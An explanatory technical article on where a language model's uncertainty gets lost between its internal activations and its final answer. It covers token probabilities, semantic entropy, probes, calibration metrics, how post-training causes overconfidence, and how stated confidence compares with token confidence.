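# Where uncertainty gets lost between a language model's internal state and its final answer

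## What a language model's uncertainty is and the stages it passes through

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, writes text one small piece at a time. Before each piece, it computes a probability for every piece that could come next. Those probabilities, and the numbers inside the network that produce them, carry some information about how likely the finished answer is to be right. For instance, when the model lacks a fact, the probability tends to spread over several candidates. Little of this information may reach the reader, because a sentence can sound equally certain whether the network had one strong candidate or five weak ones.

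The field that measures this information is called uncertainty quantification. Its main practical use is to catch hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements by a model. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) catalogues 35 methods for doing so. A related question is where the information is lost between the network and the reader, and whether it can be recovered.

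### From activations to a printed word

A language model works on tokens, which are chunks of text such as a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Its vocabulary usually contains 50,000 to 200,000 tokens (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens To Agents*). The model turns each input token into a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, then passes the lists through a stack of 12 to more than 100 layers. For each token, every layer gathers information from the earlier tokens and adds its result to that token's numbers. These intermediate numbers are called activations, and they are nearly always what "internal state" means in this literature.

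After the last layer the model multiplies the activations at the final position by a large matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. That gives one raw score per token, called a logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

$$z = W_U \cdot \mathrm{RMSNorm}(h), \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations, RMSNorm rescales it to a standard size, $W_U$ is the matrix and $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$. Softmax keeps only the differences between logits. Adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so softmax discards any information in the logits' overall level.

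Next the model picks one token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Sampling instead draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, usually after adjusting them with a parameter called temperature. A temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution, and one above 1 flattens it. Some systems also limit the draw to the few most probable tokens.

Suppose someone asks when a certain bridge opened. After the words "The bridge opened in", the model assigns 55% to 1931, 30% to 1932 and 15% to 1934. (Take each year to be a single token, though many models split numbers.) The standard measure of how spread out such a distribution is, its entropy, comes to

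$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i \approx 1.41 \text{ bits.}$$

Entropy would be 0 bits if the model were certain of one answer and 1.58 bits if it were split evenly among three, so this model is close to undecided. Greedy decoding prints "The bridge opened in 1931." It would print the same sentence if the model had assigned 99% to 1931.

Random sampling doesn't do much to show an individual reader the model's uncertainty. At temperature 1, about 55 readers in 100 would see 1931, 30 would see 1932 and 15 would see 1934. At temperature 0.5, the split would be roughly 73, 22 and 5. The answers vary between readers, but each reader still sees a single year with no sign of doubt.

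The model then takes the chosen token as its next input and discards the distribution. In *Text Generation Beyond Discrete Token Sampling*, Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead fed back a blend of the chosen token and the full distribution, with no extra training. They tested four open models on mathematics, code and science questions, and accuracy rose by an average of 1.8 percentage points. This small gain means the discarded distribution held useful information. The reader cannot recover that information, but the model still has the question in its context and could add in a later sentence that some sources give 1932.

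### Three measurements that share a name

In a paper, "the model's uncertainty" may refer to token probabilities, agreement across repeated samples, or an estimate from the model's activations. These measures can give different results for the same answer.

Token confidence comes from the probabilities of the answer's own tokens. Since long answers multiply many probabilities together and so look improbable, researchers usually take a geometric mean, for which *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) gives the formula

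$$\exp\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \ln p(t_i \mid x, t_{<i})\right),$$

where $x$ is the question and $t_1, \dots, t_m$ are the tokens of the answer. An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 scores 0.6.

Token confidence has the weakness that it also measures wording, as *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) points out for language models in general. If the model splits its 55% for 1931 evenly over three phrasings, each sentence has a probability of only about 18%, although all three give the same year. Token confidence also depends on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held each answer fixed and measured its token confidence after different prompts, across five open models and four sets of questions. The average was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally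 produced the answer. An answer's token confidence is therefore defined only for a given context.

Measuring agreement between sampled answers avoids the wording problem. This means asking the same question many times with random sampling and taking the share of samples that give the most common answer. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) group the samples by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer, and then compute entropy over the groups. Averaged over 30 combinations of model and task, this detected wrong answers clearly better than entropy over raw wordings did. The grouping can still make mistakes. In one of their examples, it counted "1998" and "1 October 1998" as conflicting answers about when a television service launched.

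Agreement between repeated answers is also the usual measure of intrinsic confidence, meaning how firmly a model holds an answer, but it cannot detect an error that the model repeats every time. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) took wrong answers that assistant models had given with a token confidence of at least 0.95 and sampled each question ten more times. The models gave the same false name in 68.4% of cases.

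The remaining measurement is a probe, a small and often linear classifier that researchers train on activations from answers already marked right or wrong. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, compared probes with token probabilities most directly. They sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 factual questions and measured how often each score ranked a right answer above a wrong one. The probe beat every score based on token probabilities in all three models, by a relative average of 40%. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

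That is good evidence that activations can hold information which the output lacks, and *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) cautiously draws the same conclusion from a wider set of probe studies. The gap was 57% for Google's Gemma and 14% for Meta's Llama, both small models from 2024, so the 40% figure is not a reliable estimate for today's systems. Probes also generalize poorly. The probe Farquhar and colleagues trained for comparison did worse than semantic entropy even on familiar kinds of question, and worse still when the questions came from a different source than its training data.

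The measurements also require different levels of access to the model. Anyone who can send it questions can measure agreement. Measuring token confidence requires the provider to release probabilities, and using a probe requires researchers to run the model on their own machines.

A spread of 55, 30 and 15 can arise because the model lacks the fact, which statisticians call epistemic uncertainty, or because the question has more than one good answer, which they call aleatoric uncertainty. The probabilities alone don't show which is the cause. If the bridge opened in stages between 1931 and 1934, for example, the spread wouldn't mean the model lacks the fact.

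### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence scores can be judged on both calibration and discrimination. Scores are calibrated if they match accuracy, so that 70% of the answers given 70% confidence are right. They discriminate well if right answers get higher scores than wrong ones. In an example from *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026), a model gives every answer 60% confidence, and 60% of its answers are right. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help a reader decide which answers to double-check.

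The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Sort the answers into bins by confidence, often ten of them, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where $B_m$ is a bin and $N$ the total number of answers. Lower is better. For discrimination the usual measure is AUROC. Take every possible pair of one right and one wrong answer, score 1 if the right one has the higher confidence and 0 if it has the lower, and average. In the formula that *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) gives, a tie counts one half, which is why a constant 60% comes out at exactly 0.5, the value for guessing.

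In a hypothetical set of 100 answers, the model gives 90% confidence to 50, of which 40 are right, and 60% confidence to the other 50, of which 25 are right. It is 10 points too confident in both groups. The table shows how two different changes to the scores affect the two measures.

| Scores | Confidence in the two groups | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 90% and 60% | 0.10 | 0.66 |
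| Lowered by 10 points | 80% and 50% | 0 | 0.66 |
| Replaced by the overall accuracy | 65% and 65% | 0 | 0.50 |

Both changes reduce the calibration error (ECE) to zero, but one also removes all the information the scores gave about individual answers, a loss that ECE doesn't measure. So a paper that reports only an improvement in ECE doesn't show whether the scores still carry that information, which matters more. *CALIBER* (2026), a study of training models to state confidence, warns that methods which improve one measure can worsen the other.

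Good discrimination is rarer than good calibration. Yona and colleagues find that published AUROC values for factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time and has an AUROC of 0.71. If it withholds its least confident answers until only 5% of the rest are wrong, it loses 52% of its right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 it still loses about 28%. The loss falls below 5% only from an AUROC of about 0.95, which they say no current method reaches on questions that depend on knowledge.

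### The stages

Between the network and a reader's belief, an answer can pass through six stages, though not every answer passes through all of them.

1. The model turns activations into logits, and logits into token probabilities.
2. Decoding picks one token at a time and drops the rest of each distribution.
3. Many current models write a reasoning trace, their working, before the final answer. Doubt in the trace may or may not carry over.
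4. The final answer can carry doubt as a hedge, such as "probably", or as a stated confidence, such as "80% sure".
5. The same model or another program may summarize the answer, and a summary can leave out the qualifiers.
6. An interface shows the result, and a person decides how far to trust it.

Training affects nearly every one of these stages. A base model has learned only to predict text, mostly from the web, and post-training turns it into an assistant. *WildTrace* (2026) describes a typical three-part recipe, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents one openly, with all the data and intermediate versions of the model. The first part is supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the model to imitate good responses to sample prompts. The second is preference optimization, which uses pairs of responses, one marked better than the other, and raises the probability of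 the better one relative to the worse one. An older version of this step first trains a reward model to predict which response people would choose, then uses its scores as the target. Direct preference optimization, the method in *Olmo 3*, skips the reward model. The third part is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains that a fixed rule replaces the learned reward model here. Huang and colleagues find that post-training as a whole damages calibration.

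### What a later stage can restore

Information theory sets a limit on any chain of this kind. Let $Y$ be the thing the reader wants to know, such as the right answer or whether the printed answer is right. Let $X$ be what one stage has to work with, and $t(X)$ what it passes on. The mutual information $I(X;Y)$ is the number of bits by which knowing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. The data processing inequality, as Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, state it, is

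$$I(t(X);Y) \le I(X;Y).$$

A step that brings in no outside evidence cannot add information about the right answer. In the example of the 100 answers, knowing an answer's confidence group removes about 0.07 of the 0.93 bits of uncertainty about whether it is right. If nothing in the text distinguishes the two groups, the text carries none of those 0.07 bits, and rewording it cannot recover them. A web search can add information because it brings in outside evidence, and so can a reader who already knows about bridges.

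The inequality counts information that nobody could extract in practice, which is an important limitation here. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. In principle it already contains the enemy's plans, since unlimited computation would reveal them, so decrypting it adds no information. But the decrypted text is far more useful to any real reader. Xu and colleagues define information relative to what a given observer can compute, and information in this sense can increase through processing. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, make the same point with AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman play at board games from little more than the rules, and with mathematicians, who derive new knowledge from axioms alone. According to *Data Checklist* (2024), the two views are compatible because processing creates no new information but can make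 existing information more usable.

For a language model, this means that a later stage can be more informative in practice than an earlier one. A weak model asked for 17 × 24 without showing its work may spread its probability over several numbers, but if it writes out the steps, the probability may concentrate on 408. The inequality still holds because the question already determined the answer. Similarly, a probe can extract a signal from the activations that was not apparent in the token probabilities.

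### Three kinds of loss

Whether anyone can repair a loss of uncertainty depends on what kind it is. Uncertainty is *removed* if the ranking of sure and unsure answers is gone, *rescaled* if the ranking remains but the numbers are inaccurate, and *unexpressed* if the information is in the model but not in the text.

Losses that only rescale the scores are easy to fix. In the table above, lowering every score by 10 points fixes the problem completely. A common general tool is temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant chosen on answers whose correctness is known. An unchanged AUROC is the sign of a pure rescaling because, as Kim and Kang note, AUROC depends only on the order of the scores.

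The last row of the table is a removal, because once every answer carries 65%, no formula applied to the scores can separate the two groups. Whether information counts as removed always depends on what is measured. Huang and colleagues report that the AUROC of semantic entropy falls from 0.78 in base models to 0.51 in their post-trained versions, so agreement between samples no longer separates right answers from wrong ones. But a probe might still find a difference in the activations. Partial removal is also common. For example, a system that reports only "high" or "low" confidence loses any finer distinctions.

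The bridge example is an unexpressed loss, because the model had probabilities of 55, 30 and 15 percent but the sentence left them out. This kind of loss can be repaired by showing the probabilities, sampling several times or getting the model to put its doubt into words, though words may express it poorly. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, compared stated confidence with token confidence in 30 models and found an average correlation of only 0.135 across individual answers. They call stated confidence a "lossy channel", and part of the problem is that the stated numbers often cluster near the top of the scale. For a reader who has only the text, an unexpressed loss is as bad as removal, but a developer with access to the network can still recover the ranking.

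Some confident errors involve no loss of uncertainty. Yona and colleagues use the term "honest mistakes" for cases where the model has high internal confidence in a false answer. If no measurement shows any doubt inside the network, no later stage has lost any, and the remedy is better knowledge or an outside check.

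## Token probabilities before and after post-training

A base model's token probabilities are often well calibrated, and post-training tends to make them overconfident. Researchers have reported this since at least 2022, but it is less clear how much of the lost calibration can be restored.

### Early results from Anthropic and OpenAI

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic base models with up to 52 billion parameters. They posed multiple-choice questions with lettered options and compared the probability the model assigned to each letter with how often that option was right. The largest models were well calibrated. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included a few solved examples. But the model had to see the options before choosing, and replacing one of them with "none of the above" made calibration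 much worse.

In a side experiment, Kadavath and colleagues tested a model after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the kind of post-training that uses a reward model. The model's probabilities looked very badly calibrated, but dividing the logits by a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three sets of questions. With two options, this changes a split of 99 to 1 into about 86 to 14. Since the same temperature worked for all three sets, RLHF seemed to have rescaled the model's uncertainty without removing it. Kadavath and colleagues warned that heavier reinforcement learning might harm calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature couldn't fix.

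OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed that post-training also made GPT-4's probabilities less well calibrated. On part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 after it. The two versions did about equally well on multiple-choice exams, so a drop in accuracy does not explain the change. The probabilities were still useful after post-training. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time. For its predecessor GPT-3.5, answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time.

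### Five pairs of models

In the most detailed comparison so far, Huang and colleagues put 22,267 factual questions to the base and post-trained versions of five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Of these, 12,509 came from PopQA, which draws on Wikidata and includes many obscure subjects, and 9,758 came from the quiz collection TriviaQA. The models answered with greedy decoding, and a program checked each answer against a list of accepted names.

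The main measure is the number of confident errors, meaning wrong answers with a token confidence of at least 0.95. A system that sends doubtful answers to a human for review would let these errors through. Two annotators checked 500 of them and confirmed that 98.6% were factual errors. The table gives the counts and the share of all answers at 0.95 or above that were wrong, calculated from the paper's figures.

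| Model | Confident errors, base → post-trained | Share of answers at 0.95+ that were wrong | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 → 1,366 (14×) | 4% → 25% | 0.097 → 0.378 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 → 1,768 (35×) | 3% → 26% | 0.042 → 0.400 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38 → 596 (16×) | 3% → 11% | 0.018 → 0.262 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 → 560 (10×) | 3% → 11% | 0.017 → 0.264 |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 → 2,061 (20×) | 4% → 23% | 0.066 → 0.371 |

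When a base model was at least 95% confident, it was wrong 3% or 4% of the time, which is about what good calibration requires. After post-training, it was wrong between 11% and 26% of the time at that confidence. The error rate rose less than the number of confident wrong answers, which grew 10- to 35-fold, because post-training also moved many right answers to at least 95% confidence. In Llama-3.1-8B, confident right answers rose from 1,406 to 4,996.

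The exact ratios are not very reliable. For Qwen3-8B, confident errors rise from 92 to 924 in a separate comparison in the same paper, which is a 10-fold increase rather than 35-fold. The paper's tables are also inconsistent about whether post-training lowered or raised the models' accuracy. This affects the ECE figures, since a 10-point fall in accuracy would by itself explain part of the increase in ECE. But every version of the numbers shows a large rise in confident errors.

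A post-trained model normally receives its input in a chat template, a format that marks which text comes from the user and which from the assistant. Huang and colleagues tested whether the template was the cause by giving three post-trained models only a question, without the template.

| Model | Base | Post-trained, with template | Post-trained, without template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
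| Llama-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

Even without the template, the post-trained models made confident errors 4 to 14 times as often as the base models, so the change in the weights clearly matters. Huang and colleagues conclude that the weights account for most of the overconfidence. Their counts don't support this for every model, because removing the template eliminated 47% of the confident errors in Mistral, 59% in Qwen and 83% in Llama. The base models' prompts also included two solved examples, which the bare prompt in the paper's appendix lacks, and Kadavath and colleagues had found that such examples improve calibration.

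### Which step of post-training does it

Tülu 3 is a post-trained version of Llama 3.1. Its intermediate versions are public, so Huang and colleagues could test it after each post-training step. The last column shows how spread out the model's probabilities were across possible first tokens of its answer.

| Stage | Confident errors | Share of answers at 0.95+ that were wrong | First-token entropy (bits) |
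|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 63 | 4% | 5.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 258 | 8% | 4.1 |
| Preference optimization (DPO) | 621 | 12% | 3.1 |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 852 | 13% | 2.8 |

Every step made the model more confident and its confidence less reliable. Answers stayed at about three tokens, so a change in length doesn't explain the trend.

Answer length distorted the results for Zephyr, a post-trained Mistral-7B. Its confident errors fell from 186 to 13 after fine-tuning, then rose to 655 after DPO. The fine-tuned version answered in longer sentences, whose ordinary words have middling probabilities that pull the average below the 0.95 threshold. With the threshold lowered to 0.80, the fine-tuned version made more confident errors than the base model (1,473 against 1,341). *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) also tested models from this family, but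 measured calibration over the meanings of answers instead of their wording. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and fine-tuned versions were better calibrated. So the evidence against preference optimization is stronger than the evidence against fine-tuning.

These results come from fairly small open models answering questions whose answer is a name or a date, and they may not carry over to long answers or to the largest current models. Outsiders can rarely repeat the test on a closed model, because the test requires access to the base version.

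### Semantic entropy

Post-training also affects how much a model's repeated answers agree with one another. Semantic entropy measures this as the entropy over groups of sampled answers with the same meaning:

$$SE = -\sum_c p(c) \log_2 p(c),$$

where $p(c)$ is the share of answers in group $c$. Suppose a model answers the question about the bridge with ten differently worded sentences, of which six give 1931, three give 1932 and one gives 1934. Entropy over the raw sentences is 3.32 bits, the same as if they had named ten different years. Semantic entropy is 1.30 bits, and it would be 0 if all ten sentences gave 1931.

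A false name that the model repeats every time has a semantic entropy of 0, just like a fact the model knows well. Huang and colleagues use this to explain why AUROC falls from 0.78 in base models to 0.51 in post-trained ones. But 0.51 is close to what they found for agreement between samples among only the answers already above 0.95 (0.535 for Mistral and 0.516 for Qwen). It may therefore describe only the most confident answers, so it isn't good evidence that semantic entropy is useless for post-trained models in general.

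Raising the sampling temperature didn't help much. Mistral repeated 68% of its confident errors at a temperature of 0.7 and 44% at 1.0. But the right answer appeared in only about 12% of samples at 1.0, and the AUROC for agreement rose only to 0.548.

### Why the training objective matters

A base model learns by minimizing log loss, which is $-\ln$ of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that, in contexts the model can't tell apart, the next token is 1931 in 60% of cases and 1932 in the other 40%. If the model gives 1931 a probability of $q$, its average loss is

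$$L(q) = -0.6 \ln q - 0.4 \ln(1-q).$$

The loss is lowest when $q$ equals the true probability, 0.6, where it is 0.67. Overconfidence raises it, to 1.85 at $q = 0.99$. Statisticians call a loss proper if it is lowest at the true probability. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* extends the argument from single tokens to whole answers, and predicts that base models answering without written reasoning should be calibrated over meanings. In its tests, this held even for models with under a billion parameters.

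Supervised fine-tuning uses log loss, as pre-training does. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) argue in *Know When You're Wrong* that it therefore produces calibrated confidence if the training data represent the task. Fine-tuning still increased confident errors in Tülu 3, perhaps because its data did not meet this condition. The change in data is a more likely cause than the loss, since pre-training used the same loss. Huang and colleagues, however, blame the loss for penalizing spread-out distributions.

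Preference optimization has a different aim. In RLHF, the new distribution $\pi$ should earn a high reward $r$ without moving too far from the old distribution $\pi_{\text{old}}$. Training therefore maximizes

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)},$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. Setting the derivative to zero, while requiring the probabilities to sum to 1, gives

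$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

DPO uses the same relation between reward and probability. Suppose the old model is split 60/40 between 1931 and 1932, the answer 1931 earns one point more reward, and $\beta$ is 0.25. The rule multiplies the odds of 1931 by $e^4 \approx 54.6$, raising them from 1.5 to about 82, which is a split of roughly 99/1. If 1932 had earned the extra point instead, its probability would have risen to about 97%. In both cases, training teaches the model which answer people prefer without adding any evidence about when the bridge opened.

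Reinforcement learning on checkable answers has the same problem, even though its reward depends on the truth. Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the same example, a model that answers 1931 with probability $q$ gets an average reward of $0.6q + 0.4(1-q)$, which is highest at $q = 1$. The best policy is always to give the most likely answer, however uncertain it is. Xie, Liu and Yao describe the same effect in the standard algorithms, where repeated updates turn even a slight advantage into near certainty.

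### The growing margin in DPO, and a cap on it

For a DPO training pair with preferred answer $y_w$ and rejected answer $y_l$, let $\Delta$ be the margin, the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of $y_w$ relative to that of $y_l$. The loss for a pair and its slope are

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln \sigma(\beta\Delta), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \Delta} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

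The slope is negative for every finite margin, so a wider margin always lowers the loss. The slope flattens as the margin widens, because the factor $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ falls from 0.5 when training starts to 0.12 when $\beta\Delta$ reaches 2 and 0.007 when it reaches 5. The factor never reaches zero, and Huang and colleagues argue that this drives the model toward certainty on facts it doesn't know.

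This endless growth depends on each pair having a single verdict. If the data contained the same pair many times, and 70% of the verdicts favored $y_w$, the loss would be lowest at $\beta\Delta = \ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$, and the margin would stop growing there. The argument also covers only the pairs used in training, so experiments are needed to show that the extra confidence spreads to unrelated factual questions.

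Huang and colleagues propose a cap on the margin:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{capped}} = -\ln \sigma\bigl(\min(\beta\Delta,\, M_{\max})\bigr), \qquad M_{\max} = M_0 \exp\left(-\gamma \frac{H}{\ln |V|}\right).$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the model's first-token distribution before DPO, $|V|$ is the vocabulary size, and $M_0$ and $\gamma$ are constants (3.8 and 1 in the main experiment). Once a pair reaches the cap, its slope is zero, so it no longer affects training. The cap is lower for prompts where the original model was unsure.

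Mistral-7B was trained for ten passes over the same preference data, with and without the cap. The starting model had already been through post-training and made 1,615 confident errors. With ordinary DPO, confident errors rose from 1,630 after the first pass to 2,409 after the eighth. With the cap, the model made 1,559 after the eighth pass, 35.3% fewer than with ordinary DPO, and its accuracy was 47.6% instead of 43.8%. Since 1,559 is close to the starting model's count, the cap mostly prevented further damage. After a single pass, it reduced confident errors by only 2.4%. Expected calibration error (ECE) still rose with the cap, from 0.279 to 0.363 over the ten passes. On Qwen3-8B, the cap made almost no difference.

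### Ownership bias

The chat template has a separate effect on calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on MMLU. Post-training raised ECE by 13 percentage points on average and the template added almost 3 more, so on this test most of the increase came from the change in weights. Accuracy rose at both steps, so a fall in accuracy can't explain the worse calibration.

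They then placed the same answer either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, or in the user's message, asked whether it was correct, and measured the probability of "true". That probability was 16 points higher on average when the answer was in the assistant's turn. The gap was wider when the models had to state their confidence as a percentage or pick a phrase from a scale. GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with a gap of 8 points in the probability of "true".

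Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this ownership bias. The experiment tested all four options of every question, so the models hadn't necessarily chosen these answers. When the answers were in the assistant's turn, the average confidence in the four options added up to between 198% and 315%, depending on the method, although only one option could be right. The total was between 135% and 243% when they were in the user's message. Kadavath and colleagues had noted in 2022 that language models usually have no explicit way to tell their own text from anyone else's, but a chat template gives them one.

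A simple way to try to reduce this bias is to move the model's answer into a user message before asking how likely the answer is to be right. This lowered expected calibration error (ECE) by 10 points on average when confidence was measured as the probability of "true", and by more for the other two methods. It doesn't change the model's weights, so overconfidence from post-training remains.

### Removed or rescaled?

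A temperature can reverse post-training only if post-training multiplied all the logits by the same factor, which the sharpening rule generally doesn't do. In the 60/40 example, dividing the new logits by 10.9 restores the original split. Suppose the old model was split 90/10 on another question, and the likelier answer again gets one extra point of reward. Its probability rises to 99.8%, and the same temperature lowers it to 64%. That is still higher than the 60% on the first question, so the two questions stay in the right order, but it is far below the original 90%.

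Uneven rewards can also change the order of the questions by confidence. If the likelier answer to the 90/10 question earns only a quarter of a point more, its probability rises to 96%, which is below the 99% for the question on which the model was much less sure before post-training. No formula applied to the final probabilities alone can recover the original order.

Evidence suggests that post-training does not rescale all of a model's logits by the same factor. In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) predicted a separate temperature for each token because RLHF shifts calibration by varying amounts. This worked better than earlier calibration methods. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that GPT-4's token probabilities remained worse calibrated than its stated confidence even after temperature scaling.

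Still, much of the ranking survives. Xie, Liu and Yao tested five post-trained models on seven tasks and found average AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.81, although ECE was as high as 0.26. They then fine-tuned one of the models, Qwen3-4B, on the same kinds of task, which lowered its ECE from 0.163 to 0.034 and raised its AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879. The lower ECE shows that fine-tuning could repair the miscalibration. The higher AUROC is harder to interpret, because the model may have learned something new from the training data, which identified the right answers.

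Token confidence is a weaker guide to correctness among the most confident answers. For answers with confidence of at least 0.95, Huang and colleagues found that it separated right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.66 in Mistral-7B and 0.72 in Qwen3-8B. Discarding the least certain fifth of these answers raised accuracy by only 3 to 6 points. They also tried five remedies that need no retraining, including prompts that ask for doubt and a second look at the answer. When required to keep at least 97% of right answers, none of the remedies removed more than 8.3% of confident errors.

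The activations still contain a usable signal of whether a confident answer is right. Huang and colleagues trained probes to tell 2,000 confident right answers from 2,000 confident errors. Near the last layer, the AUROC was 0.81 for the model they label as base and 0.80 after ten passes of DPO. In the paper's other counts, however, base versions of Mistral-7B made at most 186 confident errors, so most of the 2,000 must have come from elsewhere. At least in this model, DPO seems to have left the information in the network but made it harder to read from the output.

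The results from 2022 and 2026 are compatible. Kadavath and colleagues measured calibration on multiple-choice questions in one early RLHF model, and adjusting the temperature can fix that kind of error. Huang and colleagues studied short open answers after other kinds of post-training, and focused on probabilities clustered near 1. Post-training appears mostly to rescale the uncertainty in token probabilities, but also to remove some of it where those probabilities are near 1.

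Correcting a post-trained model's token probabilities would not by itself make its wording reflect its uncertainty. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that post-trained models produced strengtheners such as "definitely" more readily than hedges, even at the maximum sampling temperature.

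## Stated confidence compared with token probability

The simplest way to get a model to express its uncertainty in text is to ask for both an answer and the probability that it is correct. This works even with closed models, whose providers often don't release token probabilities. Since 2022, researchers have disagreed about whether the stated number is a better guide to correctness than the model's own probabilities. Some of the disagreement comes from differences in how they measured those probabilities.

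### The early comparisons

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, were the first to train a model to state calibrated confidence in its own answers. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on addition and subtraction problems, each paired with GPT-3's own answer and a percentage. The percentage was GPT-3's accuracy on problems of that type. If GPT-3 got 19% of one type of rounding problem right, they labeled every answer to that type 19%.

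They then tested the model on other kinds of arithmetic and measured the squared difference between its confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), as a percentage. On questions with many right answers, such as "Name any prime number below 208", stated confidence had an error of 22.0, against 37.4 for the probability of the answer's tokens. The model splits its probability among the right answers, so each can have a low probability even when the model is almost sure to give one of them. On multiplication and division, token probability had the lower error, at 10.4 against 15.5 for stated confidence. Giving every answer the same fixed confidence had an error of 15.3 on those problems, so stated confidence did no better than a fixed value.

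*Just Ask for Calibration* prompted five post-trained assistants to state their confidence as a number, without special training. On trivia questions, GPT-4's stated confidence had a calibration error (ECE) of 0.024, compared with 0.078 for the model's probabilities. For ChatGPT, the figures were 0.068 and 0.140. Asking for several guesses, each with a probability, often reduced the error further. With four guesses instead of one, ChatGPT's ECE on science questions fell from 0.234 to 0.065.

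But the "probabilities" in these comparisons were the share of ten sampled answers that agreed with the most common one, not token probabilities, which most of the providers didn't release. So when GPT-4's stated confidence remained better calibrated after temperature scaling, it was also being compared with agreement between samples.

Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, reached the opposite conclusion about agreement. They had GPT-3.5 work through each question five times and used the share of matching answers as its confidence. Across five sets of questions, agreement averaged an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.56 for stated confidence. The gap was wider on school arithmetic, at 0.93 against 0.55.

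### One answer in three contexts

Kim and Kang asked how much comparisons of stated confidence with token probability depend on the text that precedes the answer when researchers measure that probability. They tested five open post-trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four datasets, which covered trivia, science, common misconceptions, and four school and university subjects. Each of the 20 combinations of model and dataset had 734 to 1,155 questions.

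Suppose the question is when the bridge opened. The prompt, taken from *Just Ask for Calibration*, asks for the model's best guess, as short as possible, and the probability that the guess is correct. The model writes 1931 and 0.9. Kim and Kang keep both fixed, along with the verdict on whether 1931 is right. They then feed 1931 back to the model after different texts and compute its token confidence each time:

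- **Bare question.** The user's message contains the question and the label "Answer:", and the model's reply starts directly with 1931. Average token confidence in this context was 0.15.
- **Label in the reply.** The user's message contains only the question. The label "Answer:" now opens the model's reply, just before 1931. The average was 0.19.
- **Original prompt.** The user's message contains the full request for a short guess and a probability. The reply opens with "Guess:", followed by 1931, exactly as when the model first produced it. The average was 0.73.

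The stated 0.9 is the same throughout. The table gives the averages over the 20 settings.

| Score | ECE (lower is better) | AUROC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token confidence, bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token confidence, label in the reply | 0.297 | 0.549 |
| Token confidence, original prompt | 0.308 | 0.757 |

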